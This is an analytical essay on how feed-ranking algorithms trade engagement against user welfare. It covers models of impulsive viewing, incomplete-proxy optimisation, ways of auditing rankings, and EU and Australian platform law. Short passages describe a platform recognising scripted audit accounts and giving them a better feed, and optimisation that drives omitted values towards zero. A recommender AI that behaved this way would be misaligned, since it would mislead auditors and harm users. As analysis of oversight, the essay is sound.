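The level of moreishness that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no surplus, just as the monopolist in the earlier example left Asha with none. The monopolist did so for profit, but this platform might earn nothing from its users and sincerely believe that it was helping them.

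More detailed session data may not solve the problem. It would let a platform tell the last two rows apart, because session lengths vary more in the last one. But span and moreishness affect session length in the same way, so swapping their values leaves the share of sessions of every length unchanged. If v is 4, for example, a feed with a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.5 is worth 14 to the user. Swapping the two numbers reduces this to 2, although sessions still average 6 items.

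### When more engagement is better

A platform cannot set p, q and v directly. It changes things like the length of videos or the mix of topics, which may change all three at once. In the model, a platform's "content manifold" is the set of combinations it can reach. The crisps and the salad lie on different manifolds, and whether engagement is a good guide depends on which manifold the platform is on.

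*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* proves that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, either it is more moreish than the best content or it has a longer span and a lower value. The second can happen without any impulsive behaviour. Suppose someone wants to mend a tap, and the time each video takes is worth 1 to them. A clear set of videos has a value of 3 per item and a span of 0.5, so the user watches two and gains 4. A padded series has a value of 1.5 per item and a span of 0.8, so the user watches five and gains 2.5. A platform that maximises session length will choose the padded series.

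Engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, because longer sessions then mostly reflect a longer span. Suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.1, every item's average value is within 0.05 of 2, and the best content holds users for 10 items. By the paper's formula, users lose at most 1.2 of a possible benefit of about 10 if the platform picks the most engaging content.

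Moreishness is not always bad. Jokes can make a science video both better and harder to stop watching. Suppose the span is 0.8 and value rises with moreishness p, so that v = 2 + p. As p goes from 0 to 0.55, the user's benefit rises from 5 to 6.5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.90. Sessions keep getting longer, from 5 items at p = 0 to 6.2 at p = 0.55 and 14.5 at p of about 0.90, so the platform can't tell from session length when it has passed the best point for the user.

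### Return visits

Opening an app is probably a more deliberate act than staying on it, so the number of people who come back might be a better guide to what users want than how long they stay. In an example of how this could work, v stays at 2 and q at 0.8, but users differ in what else they could do, with W spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Moreishness (p) | Average session of those who visit | Share of users who visit | Items per potential user | Benefit per potential user |
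|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 83% | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 56% | 5 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 36% | 5 | 1.8 |

As users become worse off, session length rises and the share of users who visit falls. These changes exactly offset each other, so total consumption stays the same. Of the three measures, only the share of users who visit moves in the same direction as the benefit to users. A platform that compared two versions of its feed on all three measures would have good evidence that the more moreish version was worse.

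This depends on the reflective self deciding whether to visit. People often open apps on impulse, or because a friend has sent them a link. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) allows for this with a model in which both selves can bring the user back. Each session temporarily raises the rate at which the user returns, and the part of that increase due to moreishness fades faster than the part due to value. In the paper's main simulations it fades four times as fast, so after one unit of time about 2% of the moreishness effect remains, compared with 37% of the value effect. A return the next day would then be better evidence of value than a return ten minutes later.

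Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, a platform with enough data could separate the two effects using only what it showed users and when they came back. In their simulation, ranking by the estimated value gave users the greatest benefit possible. Ranking by engagement gave roughly half as much when users' impulsive and reflective tastes were even slightly opposed.

The amount of data needed can be large, however. One simulation used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single user, which would take someone who opened an app ten times a day about 280 years to produce. The platform would have to pool data from people with similar tastes, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest. The proof also assumes that what users see does not depend on when they previously visited, whereas most personalised feeds respond to every visit.

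Habits are a more basic problem. The method cannot tell moreishness from value if both fade at the same speed, and the model leaves out long-term addiction. Someone who has checked an app every morning for years might keep doing so long after it stopped being useful. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) similarly argues that targeting long-term retention often fails to address addiction and weakened relationships, or makes them worse. Maximising the number of daily users would also bring back the original problem, since sufficiently moreish content can raise that number too.

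Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that value to users and long-term retention tend to go together. Return visits may therefore be a better guide to what users value than watch time is on average, but they may still mislead for the users who most need protection.

### Asking users, or interrupting them

Surveys produce too few answers to rank every item, but a platform may need only a few to find out whether its content is more like crisps or salad. It could ask users how many items they had meant to watch. If they meant to watch 5 on average but watched 9, then 4 were unwanted, and solving p/(1 − p) = 4 gives a moreishness, p, of 0.8.

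The platform could also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. In the two-selves model, people mostly want very long sessions if q is greater than p, and mostly don't want them if p is greater than q. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the platform should help people stop.

Minimising unwanted time would be the wrong goal, because a user who never visits has none. In the example where moreishness also made videos better, the best feed for the user still included about 1.2 unwanted items per session.

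Ratings of individual items raise another difficulty, because recommending a worthy item does no good if nobody picks it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, describe how one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. In their model, an item has some "enrichment", which is whatever the user really wants from it, and some "temptation", which is its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but enrichment counts for more in the rating. Suppose the weights are:

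pull when choosing = ¼ enrichment + ¾ temptation

rating = ¾ enrichment + ¼ temptation

The user picks the option with the strongest pull, on or off the platform. On one evening, the alternative to the platform is online gambling, which has an enrichment of 0 and a pull of 4.5. On another evening, it is studying for an exam, which has an enrichment of 9 and a pull of 2.25.

| Platform recommends | Enrichment | Rating | Pull | User gets, if the alternative is gambling | User gets, if the alternative is studying |
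|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking by ratings puts the documentary first, and the would-be gambler ignores it and gambles. Ranking by clicks puts the cat videos first, which is slightly better for the gambler but much worse for the student. A platform with both ratings and clicks could calculate each item's enrichment, which with these weights is (3 × rating − pull) ÷ 2. But it would also need to know what the user would otherwise be doing, because the best recommendation for the gambler is the science show, while the best one for the student is something easy to resist.

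A recommender sometimes serves its users best by recommending nothing. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes a rule for outings under which the system suggests a restaurant only if the chance that the meal will be worth the trip is above a set threshold. If no restaurant qualifies, the system can leave the user to choose alone.

Anwar and colleagues found that their method beat rankings based on ratings or clicks in simulations. They also tested it on a public set of 32 million film ratings. The data didn't include which films people had turned down, so the researchers simulated the choices, and they assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings. The test therefore shows that the method works if their model of viewers is right, but it is little evidence that real viewers behave that way. The researchers expect the method to work better on services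 where people choose what to watch than on feeds, where seeing an item and consuming it are almost the same thing.

A platform can look for signs that its content is moreish without asking users, by interrupting them and seeing who leaves. The two-selves model treats a break reminder as an item with no value and no pull that leaves the user's appetite for content unchanged. In the feed with a span and moreishness of 0.8, replacing one item in ten with a break shortens sessions from 9 items to about 8.1 and nearly doubles the user's benefit, from 1 to 1.9. In a feed that isn't moreish at all, the same change reduces the user's benefit from 5 to 4.4, because the breaks waste time. Many departures straight after a break would therefore suggest that the content is moreish.

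If turning on autoplay adds far more viewing of celebrity gossip than of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. If each suggested thumbnail has a 20% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, a screen with five thumbnails has a 67% chance of including at least one that does, and a screen with ten has an 89% chance. More thumbnails also give the reflective self better options, so some number is best for the user, and a platform that maximises engagement will usually show more than that. It can also show too few, because users who fear getting drawn in may be pickier and leave sooner when there are more options.

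All of these inferences need some prior idea of how a design change affects impulsive behaviour. The platform cannot get that from the data alone.

### Signals that users send on purpose

Users can also try to correct what a platform infers about them, for example by scrolling past gossip they would rather not see. Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead a user must plan for this to be worthwhile in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*.

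In Shirali's model, the reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. Tempting items keep everyone watching for longer, but some users benefit more from rewarding ones. The platform aims to maximise viewing and offers tempting items by default, because enough users are happy with them. A user who prefers rewarding items can reveal this only by refusing tempting ones.

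Suppose a tempting item is worth 0.9 to this user and a rewarding one is worth 1. Refusing a tempting item costs 0.9 now and brings an extra 0.1 on each later item, so the user needs nine later items to break even. If a and b are the values of the tempting and rewarding items, refusing is worthwhile only if:

planning horizon > b ÷ (b − a)

The planning horizon is roughly how many items ahead the user takes into account, and here it has to be more than 10. Users with shorter horizons accept whatever the platform offers, so it keeps offering tempting items. If the tempting item were worth only 0.5, a horizon of just over 2 would be enough. Users therefore have to plan furthest ahead when the tempting content is almost as good as the alternative. The loss on each item is then small, but it can add up over thousands.

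Suppose the user can also press a button to show disinterest, which takes 0.05 in effort, and that tempting items hold the user twice as long as rewarding ones. The user can press the button and still accept tempting items slightly less than half of the time, because at that rate the platform gets less viewing from tempting items than from rewarding ones. The initial sacrifice falls from 0.9 to about 0.5, which is half of 0.9 plus the effort of pressing the button, and the required horizon falls from 10 to 6.

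The button works like the degree in Spence's model because only users who want something different have a reason to accept the loss of utility from pressing it. That loss has to be small, though. If it were 0.45, the required horizon would be 10 again.

Steering is much easier for users with common tastes, because the platform gains more by responding to them, so the burden falls mainly on people with unusual tastes. That burden is probably heavier in practice than in the model, because Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the platform interprets their behaviour perfectly. People who scroll past a post rarely know whether the platform has counted that as a refusal. X's "not interested" button is a clearer signal, but many users may not know how it affects their feed.

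### Objectives that leave something out

A platform could respond to all this by adding terms to its formula, such as survey answers, return visits and button presses. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens if the formula still leaves out something that matters. They call such a formula an incomplete proxy, a stand-in that covers only part of the real goal.

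One of their examples is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true objective is the sum of the four. Users' attention and space on the screen are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. With illustrative starting values, and assuming that no amount can fall below zero, optimisation could proceed as follows:

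| Stage | Each included attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises the true total, because the system had neglected the attributes the proxy includes, and improving them is worth the loss in the others. After the second row, each further gain in the proxy lowers the true total, and the last gain of 0.1 lowers it by almost 2. Anyone who stopped an experiment at the second row would have concluded that the proxy worked well.

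Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general version of this result. Optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually make outcomes arbitrarily bad if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when there are diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition matters for feeds. In the two-selves model, users can lose no more than their whole benefit from the app, because they would foresee a larger loss and stay away. Omitted attributes such as sleep or friendships could fall further if users don't connect the loss with the app.

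They also show that updating the proxy can help. The designers should include whatever is currently most worth improving and revise the formula as that changes. In the example, the designers would start with the same two attributes and stop at the second row, when all four are equally worth improving. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes things slowly enough for people to react. The designers must also be able to see the state of all four attributes, even those they cannot write into the formula. That is difficult for a feed, where community well-being is left out of the formula because it is so hard to measure.

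*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) adds a reason why impulsive behaviour may dominate even a broad formula. Fast reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more consistent between people, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained to predict behaviour accurately will favour them. Suppose a platform gives equal weight to a click and to a survey answer saying that a post was worth the time. The predicted probability of a click ranges from 10% to 90% between posts, but the predicted probability of that survey answer ranges only from 45% to 55%, because the platform cannot predict it well. Clicks will then determine almost the whole order of posts, despite the equal weights.

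Lerman also argues that feedback makes the problem worse, and cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked them by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site, and quality was a poor predictor of success. Downloads therefore partly reflect which songs the site happened to show first. The experiment supports the claim about feedback, but Lerman offers no new test of the claim that prediction favours impulsive reactions. The wider suggestion that the same process explains political polarisation and poor mental health is even more speculative, and Lerman acknowledges that the causal effects of social media on mental health are disputed.

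### Should the reflective self decide?

All of the two-selves calculations use the reflective self's preferences as the standard for what is good for the user. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* presents this as a choice of perspective and notes that a person could equally be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether enrichment means stated preferences, long-term benefits or something else.

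The choice greatly affects the results. In the feed with a span and moreishness of 0.8, the user gains only 1, because the model assigns no value to the last four items. But the user watched them and may have enjoyed them. If each was worth 0.6, the user gained 3.4. If each was worth more than 1, the user was better off than with the feed that was not moreish, and the reflective self was wrong to want to leave.

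The judgment that engagement is a poor measure of what users want could easily be wrong. People may say they want documentaries because that sounds respectable, or regret an evening of silly videos because they think they should. A planner who has never worked a night shift may also undervalue what those videos give someone who is tired after one.

Some people ask for help resisting their own impulses. If more users add break reminders as a platform's engagement rises, those users probably don't want everything they watch. They know what the videos are like, and nobody is pressing them to watch less.

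A user's considered interest, as defined at the start, does not always match what their reflective self prefers. Someone could think carefully about both their reflective and impulsive preferences and decide to limit their use on weekday evenings but follow impulse on Fridays. That judgement is hard to observe. If a user sets a thirty-minute limit and removes it two weeks later, the platform's logs would not show whether they gave in to temptation or found that the limit was too strict.

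## What about a ranking can be verified

The user who removed the thirty-minute limit may know why they did it but be unable to prove the reason to anyone else. In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how people write and enforce agreements, a fact is observable if the parties can see it. It is verifiable if an outsider with the power to enforce the agreement, such as a court or regulator, can also establish it at reasonable cost.

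*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward functions that designers give AI systems with incomplete contracts. Ideally, a contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, which the paper calls a complete contingent contract. Real contracts fall short because people can't foresee everything, writing it all down costs too much, and some facts are "non-contractible", meaning that nobody can observe them or no enforcer can verify them. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons.

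LaCroix lists non-verifiability as a separate problem from adverse selection and moral hazard. Users might see exactly what a platform is doing to them and still have no evidence that a court would accept.

### Why an unverifiable duty has no force

Suppose a law requires platforms to rank by users' considered interest. In the earlier example, a platform that ranked by engagement instead would earn an extra 2 per user. Let F be the fine per user, t the chance that a court fines a platform that broke the law, and f the chance that it wrongly fines one that obeyed. The law deters a platform only if:

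(t − f) × F > 2

If the evidence looks the same whether or not the platform obeyed, t equals f and the left side is zero, however large the fine. A bigger fine then only makes every platform more expensive to run, whether or not it obeys. If the evidence catches 60% of guilty platforms and 10% of innocent ones, a fine above 4 works. But an innocent platform would then pay at least 0.4 per user on average, and the platform that served its users in that example was already losing 1.

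Facts that are observable but not verifiable can still influence a platform, because people can act on them without a court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe relational contracts, which private parties enforce themselves, for example by ending a valuable relationship. Users do this when they delete a bad app, but it works only if they notice soon enough that the app is bad.

Someone who wants stronger enforcement could try to verify any of four things about a ranking.

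| | Who sees it | How an outsider could check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of one item | The user, after consuming it, and partly the platform | Inspection, independent raters | Whether the ranking was at fault |
| The list on the screen | The user and the platform | Test accounts, donated data, platform records | What the platform left out, and why |
| The objective and weights | The platform | Published code, cryptographic proofs, inspection | Whether the objective is good for users |
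| The effect on welfare | Nobody completely | Randomised experiments, surveys | Anything the experiment did not measure |

### The quality of one item

Outsiders can often verify facts about an item. A fact-checker can show that a commentator invented a quotation, and a laboratory can show that a blender overheats. Maria can judge fairly well whether a twenty-minute video was worth her time, but a regulator can only rely on what she says, which was also the weakness of the money-back guarantee.

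One bad item is also poor evidence against a ranking, since even good rankings contain some, so a larger sample is more useful. Suppose 10% of the items in a good ranking are bad, compared with 20% in a poor one, and an auditor asks independent raters to judge 100 items. If the auditor fails every ranking with 15 or more bad items, about 7% of good rankings will fail and about 8% of poor ones will pass. With 400 items and a cut-off of 60, both error rates fall below 1%.

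This requires raters who agree on what a bad item is. They would probably agree about a scam, but they have no good way to decide whether half an hour of silly videos was worth it to a nurse coming off a night shift.

### The list on the screen

Each user's list is different and changes by the minute, so outsiders have no public copy to consult. Researchers can generate lists with test accounts (sock puppets), which usually scroll and click according to a script. Because researchers control how these accounts behave, they can find out what the ranking responds to.

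Suppose 50 test accounts watch every gossip video to the end, and 50 otherwise identical accounts skip them. Even accounts with the same script will see somewhat different feeds, so researchers need to measure this background variation first. If accounts with the same script have 70% of the posts in their feeds in common, and accounts with different scripts have 50% in common, the difference in watching gossip reduces the overlap by about 20 percentage points.

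An experiment with scripted accounts would prove that the ranking responds when an account watches gossip. It would reveal much less about how the ranking affects people, because scripted accounts have no friends or deadlines and cannot regret what they watch. A platform could also detect the accounts and give them a better feed, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software recognised an emissions test.

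Another method is data donation, in which volunteers install a browser extension that copies the posts they see and sends them to researchers. The data then come from real users with real histories. But people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and an extension in a desktop browser misses whatever they see in a phone app. The copies also include posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Like data from test accounts, donated data don't include the posts that the platform considered and rejected, so a researcher can't compare a feed with the best feasible one.

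For a simple enough rule, however, the list is nearly all the evidence an auditor needs. Suppose a platform promises to show every post from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Anyone can check the order from the posting times, and one older post above a newer one breaks the promise. Missing posts are harder to find, because the auditor has to collect posts from the followed accounts and look for them in the feed. If the platform leaves out 2% of them, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one missing post. Some posts will be missing for innocent reasons, such as deletion by their authors.

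A promise to show "the posts most worth your time" is compatible with almost any list.

### What X's code reveals

X is the only major social network to publish parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The first release, in March 2023, was a sprawl of separate services with hundreds of hand-engineered features, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. The version of 15 May 2026 is mostly a single transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

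The newer code is easier to read but probably less informative. Engineers had to write down each hand-engineered feature, so a reader of the 2023 code could see what information they thought relevant. In a neural network, predictions depend mostly on the trained parameters, which are numbers set from data during training. These parameters determine the predicted probability of a reply, while the action weights determine only how much that prediction counts.

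X's owner, Elon Musk, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish all the code that determines which ordinary posts and adverts people see, and to do so again every four weeks with notes on the changes. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported ten days later that X had released the complete source code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, described both the 2023 and 2026 code to Engadget as "redacted" and said the releases give only a pretence of transparency. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out that the January release doesn't disclose which user interactions X trained the model on or when they took place.

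Later versions gave more detail, and the August code included the action weights. By December, though, the code also had the rule that depends on a switch outside the public files. The releases show which steps a post goes through and which predictions enter the score, and they let outsiders correct rumours such as the one about 468 likes. But they don't prove that the company runs the same code on its servers. Even if it does, outsiders could not tell what the system is optimised to do, for reasons that apply to any platform.

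Much of the objective can be in the training data. Suppose published code ranks videos by "predicted satisfaction". The data might record users as satisfied if they said in a survey that the video was worth their time, or it might instead record them as satisfied if they watched for more than thirty seconds. The code could be identical in both cases, but the feeds would be very different.

An outsider who also had the trained parameters could run the model on invented users and posts to see which posts scored highest. This would show how the model behaves, but checking whether its predictions were accurate would require data on what real users did next.

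Experiment results matter because a platform can pursue a goal that isn't in its ranking formula. Suppose engineers test 20 changes to the weights on likes and replies, and the effects on session length follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1%. If the company keeps only the changes that lengthen sessions, it will keep about ten, each adding about 0.8%. Sessions end up roughly 8% longer, although the formula still mentions only likes and replies. To discover this, an outsider would need to know which experiments the company ran and how it decided which changes to keep.

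### Proof without disclosure

Platforms have some good reasons for secrecy. Spammers could use the trained parameters to work out how to get their posts to the top, and the data that go into a ranking include people's private behaviour. Cryptography offers a way to prove that a particular model produced a ranking without revealing the model. It could work as follows:

1. The platform publishes a fingerprint of its model, a short string of characters computed from all the parameters. Changing any parameter would change the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the parameters.
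2. Each time the platform ranks posts for a user, it also records fingerprints of the inputs and of the resulting list.
3. An auditor picks some of these lists at random. For each one, the platform produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the published fingerprint belongs to a model that turns those inputs into that list, and reveals nothing else about the model.
4. The auditor checks the proofs with public software.

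Producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the ranking, so proving every list would be impractical for a large feed. Checking a random sample of lists is a good substitute. If the platform used a different model for 1% of lists, 500 random checks would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of them. The platform has to record its fingerprints before it learns which lists the auditor will pick, or it could use the correct model only for those lists.

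A valid proof would rule out staff quietly moving a favoured account up the list after scoring, unless the published fingerprint covered a rule for doing so. It would not show that the inputs were complete, because if the platform dropped a post before ranking began, the proof would still be valid for the posts that remained. It also would not show whether the model served users well or had learned to exploit their worst habits.

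The main benefit would be commitment. In the model where users can check products at a cost, a platform that could commit to a rule made fewer false recommendations. A platform can still replace a recommender model that has a public fingerprint, but users would know that it had changed, even if they could not tell whether the change was for the better. Even a rule that every shopper understands can leave some of them worse off.

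### The effect on users

The effect on welfare is the hardest of the four to verify, because even the user sees only part of it. The best available evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign users to the ranking or the baseline. If the two groups then differ greatly in, say, sleep or reported satisfaction, the ranking is very likely the cause.

Platforms routinely run experiments of this kind for their own purposes. A regulator with access to the results could learn things that outside researchers would take years to discover, or might never discover. But a platform could choose to hand over only the favourable results. If a ranking does nothing for users, but each experiment has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, a platform that runs 20 experiments has a 64% chance of getting at least one favourable result. A regulator needs the full list of experiments, and preferably a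 record, made before each one began, of what it was meant to measure.

Even a complete set of experimental results would verify only average effects on the outcomes measured while the experiments ran. A six-week trial can't detect a habit that takes three years to become a burden. An average effect of zero could mean that a ranking does nothing, or that it helps users with time to spare as much as it hurts those with deadlines.

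A law about welfare therefore needs a measurable proxy, such as a survey score or a limit on session length, which brings back the problem of incomplete proxies. A platform that had to halve its average session, for example, could send a notification an hour later to start a second one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe two responses to this problem in contracts. The parties may leave out a term they could enforce, because enforcing it would encourage bad behaviour in areas they can't control. Or they may leave a term vague on purpose and let a better-informed third party decide its meaning later. Recent laws on platforms rely heavily on vague terms, alongside a few duties that are easy to check.

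### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must state the main parameters in plain language, why some matter more than others, and any options users have for changing them. Auditors can compare this explanation with the code. But an explanation as vague as "we show posts that are likely to interest you" would be true of nearly every ranking in the earlier sections, including those that gave users no benefit.

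Stricter rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. These include services run by Meta, X, Google and TikTok and, since August 2026, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. As summarised by Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, their duties include:

- assessing and reducing "systemic risks", among them serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being;
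- offering at least one version of the recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour;
- undergoing independent audits;
- giving researchers access to data, and explaining their algorithms to regulators.

The non-profiled option is the easiest of these to check from outside. A researcher could create two test accounts that follow the same people but have watched very different videos, and see whether their feeds differ by more than those of two identical accounts. A feed could pass this test without being chronological or good. For example, a platform could show everyone the videos that hold most people's attention longest, which requires no profiles and could make the feed very hard to stop watching.

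Auditors can examine a platform's objective and experiments from the inside, but the platform pays them, which creates another principal–agent problem. Researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, such as whether feeds harm teenagers' mental health. A project on whether an ordinary adult's feed is only half as good as it could be may not qualify.

If the European Commission finds that one of these large services has broken the rules, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover and order it to change its practices. For the engagement-driven platform in the earlier example, which brought in 5 per user, the largest fine would be 0.3 per user, compared with a gain of 2. Even with perfect evidence, a single fine would be too small to deter that platform. The order to change would matter more, if the Commission could tell whether the platform had obeyed it. Peers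 notes that a company can also avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments. This gives platforms a legal way to bind themselves, again only if the Commission can tell whether they have complied.

So far, the Commission has got furthest with things that outsiders can see. In December 2025, in its first decision against a company under the Act, it fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data, not over its ranking. *Elon Musk’s X to open source new algorithm in seven days* reported that in January 2026 the Commission extended an order for X to keep material about its algorithms and the spread of illegal content until the end of the year. Such orders matter when a ranking changes every few weeks, because nobody can check an old version that the company has deleted.

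In July 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook broke the Act through features that encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. Anybody can confirm that an app has a particular feature, so such disputes are mainly about what the feature does to people. A preliminary finding is not a final decision, and the company can contest it.

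Users with their own evidence may have to rely on the authorities to act on it. As of October 2026, according to Peers, the courts had not settled whether individuals can sue platforms for breaking the Act.

### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia's parliament passed a similar law, the Digital Duty of Care, on 25 November 2026. The opposition has promised to repeal it if it wins the 2028 election. Both the opposition and the US government argue that the law will lead platforms to censor lawful speech (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), the law will require platforms to ask new and existing users whether their default feed should include personalised recommendations or show only the friends and creators they follow.

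The plan doesn't promise a chronological feed, although some coverage called it one. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the choice determines which accounts the posts come from, but not their order. On that description, a platform could still put the followed accounts' angriest posts first. Users will easily be able to check whether they follow everyone in the feed and whether the app keeps their choice the next day. Keeping the choice is a real improvement on apps that have a "following" tab but go back to recommendations at every visit.

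Much depends on rules that the government has yet to finish, and the wider duty takes effect only after a 12-month transition. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the draft published in September, shows how hard the drafting is. It defined a recommender feature as one that selects material using any information the service has associated with a user's account. That information includes the list of accounts a user follows, so read literally, the definition also covers a feed of followed accounts, which is supposed to be the alternative to a recommender feed.

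The draft's central duty was deliberately vague, requiring companies to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of preventing it. More precise duties would help a regulator decide afterwards whether a company had done so. Companies had to assess their risks in writing every year and before any change that might create new ones, keep the assessments for six years, and give them to the regulator within 30 days of a request. The draft also provided for approved researchers and a data access scheme, and defined "sock puppet identity". The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) adds audits of certain services and stronger powers to gather evidence.

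The maximum penalty in the final law is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But the duty concerns harm, so a feed that only wastes some of its users' time and is much worse than it could be would probably not breach it.

### A rule that is easy to check or a ranking that is better

The easiest ranking to verify shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, but it favors accounts that post often. Suppose someone follows 50 friends who post once a day and 5 news sites that post 20 times a day. The news sites supply 100 of the 150 daily posts, so two-thirds of the feed comes from 5 of the 55 accounts. Creators who notice this have a reason to post more often. The ranking also leaves out great posts by strangers unless someone the user follows shares them.

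Whether to accept these faults depends on how likely the platform is to do better when nobody can check. In the comparison of feeds in the first section, a chronological feed was worth 25 to the user with time to spare and 5 to the user with a deadline. Suppose a personalised ranking has a chance s of being the best feasible one, and is otherwise an engagement ranking. Its expected value is then:

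user with time to spare: 55s + 30(1 − s) = 30 + 25s

user with a deadline: 30s − 10(1 − s) = 40s − 10

The first user should prefer the personalised feed even if it is certain to be an engagement ranking. The second should prefer it only if s is above 37.5%. Requiring a chronological feed for everyone would therefore hurt the first user, while keeping everyone on the personalised feed could hurt the second.

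Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies often say people claim to prefer feeds without an algorithm but use them less. Hutchinson then asks whether less use is such a bad thing. In the example, switching from the engagement ranking to the chronological feed cuts both users' time from 40 minutes to 20. One user ends up worse off by 5 and the other better off by 15, so we can't tell from the fall in use whether the switch was good for them.

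Letting people choose, as Australia plans to, suits both users if they know which kind they are. Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026) quotes experts who criticised the choice as all-or-nothing, with little room for nuanced preferences. Some improvements would leave the feed almost as easy to verify. If it showed at most three posts a day from each account, the five news sites would supply 15 posts out of 65, or 23%, and anybody could still check the rule by counting. Finding the stranger's great post would still require predictions about the user, which would bring back most of the problems of verification.

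Offering a chronological feed, whose order users can check, may also improve the personalised ranking, which nobody can check. Competition did little to protect Ben when all his friends were on one app, because leaving the app meant losing them. A chronological feed inside the same app lets him leave the personalised ranking and keep his friends. If the chronological feed is worth 5 to a user who would get nothing from leaving the app, the platform has to make its personalised feed worth at least 5 to keep that user from switching, assuming the user can tell roughly what each feed is worth.

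The platform then has a reason to make the option worse, just as the monopolist lowered the quality of Asha's version to make it less tempting to Ben. It could fill the chronological feed with extra adverts, slow it down or hide the setting. A rule that covered only the order of posts would allow all of this, so a regulator would also need to require equal treatment of both feeds. It could check much of that with test accounts, by counting the adverts, measuring each feed's loading time and counting the taps needed to switch.

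## What platforms maximise, and what disciplines them

A platform has a reason to spoil its chronological feed only if it earns more from the personalised one. The earlier examples simply assumed this, with an engagement ranking bringing in 5 per user and a serving ranking 3. The usual argument for the assumption goes like this:

1. A platform's revenue rises with engagement.
2. Platforms rank items to raise their revenue.
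3. Users cannot easily leave.
4. Rankings therefore depart from users' interests.

The conclusion also requires that the most engaging ranking is not the best one for users, which the first three premises don't establish. Engagement is a good guide to users' interests for some content and a bad one for other content, as the and salad example showed. The three premises are also only partly true, and whether the first holds depends on who pays.

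### What each kind of funding rewards

A platform that sells adverts earns:

revenue = users × hours per user × adverts per hour × price per advert

More hours of use bring in more money if nothing else changes, but those hours depend partly on how many adverts a platform runs. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, varied the number of adverts per hour for almost 35 million listeners to the internet radio service Pandora and kept the differences in place for 21 months. People who heard more adverts listened less, and the effect was about three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found.

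A company that relies on short tests can therefore make its service worse and lose money. Suppose a change raises revenue per hour of listening by 4%, and listening falls by 2% in a one-month test. The change seems to add about 2% to total revenue. But if listening eventually falls by 6%, total revenue drops by about 2%. Here the platform's long-run interest is closer to the user's than its short-run interest is.

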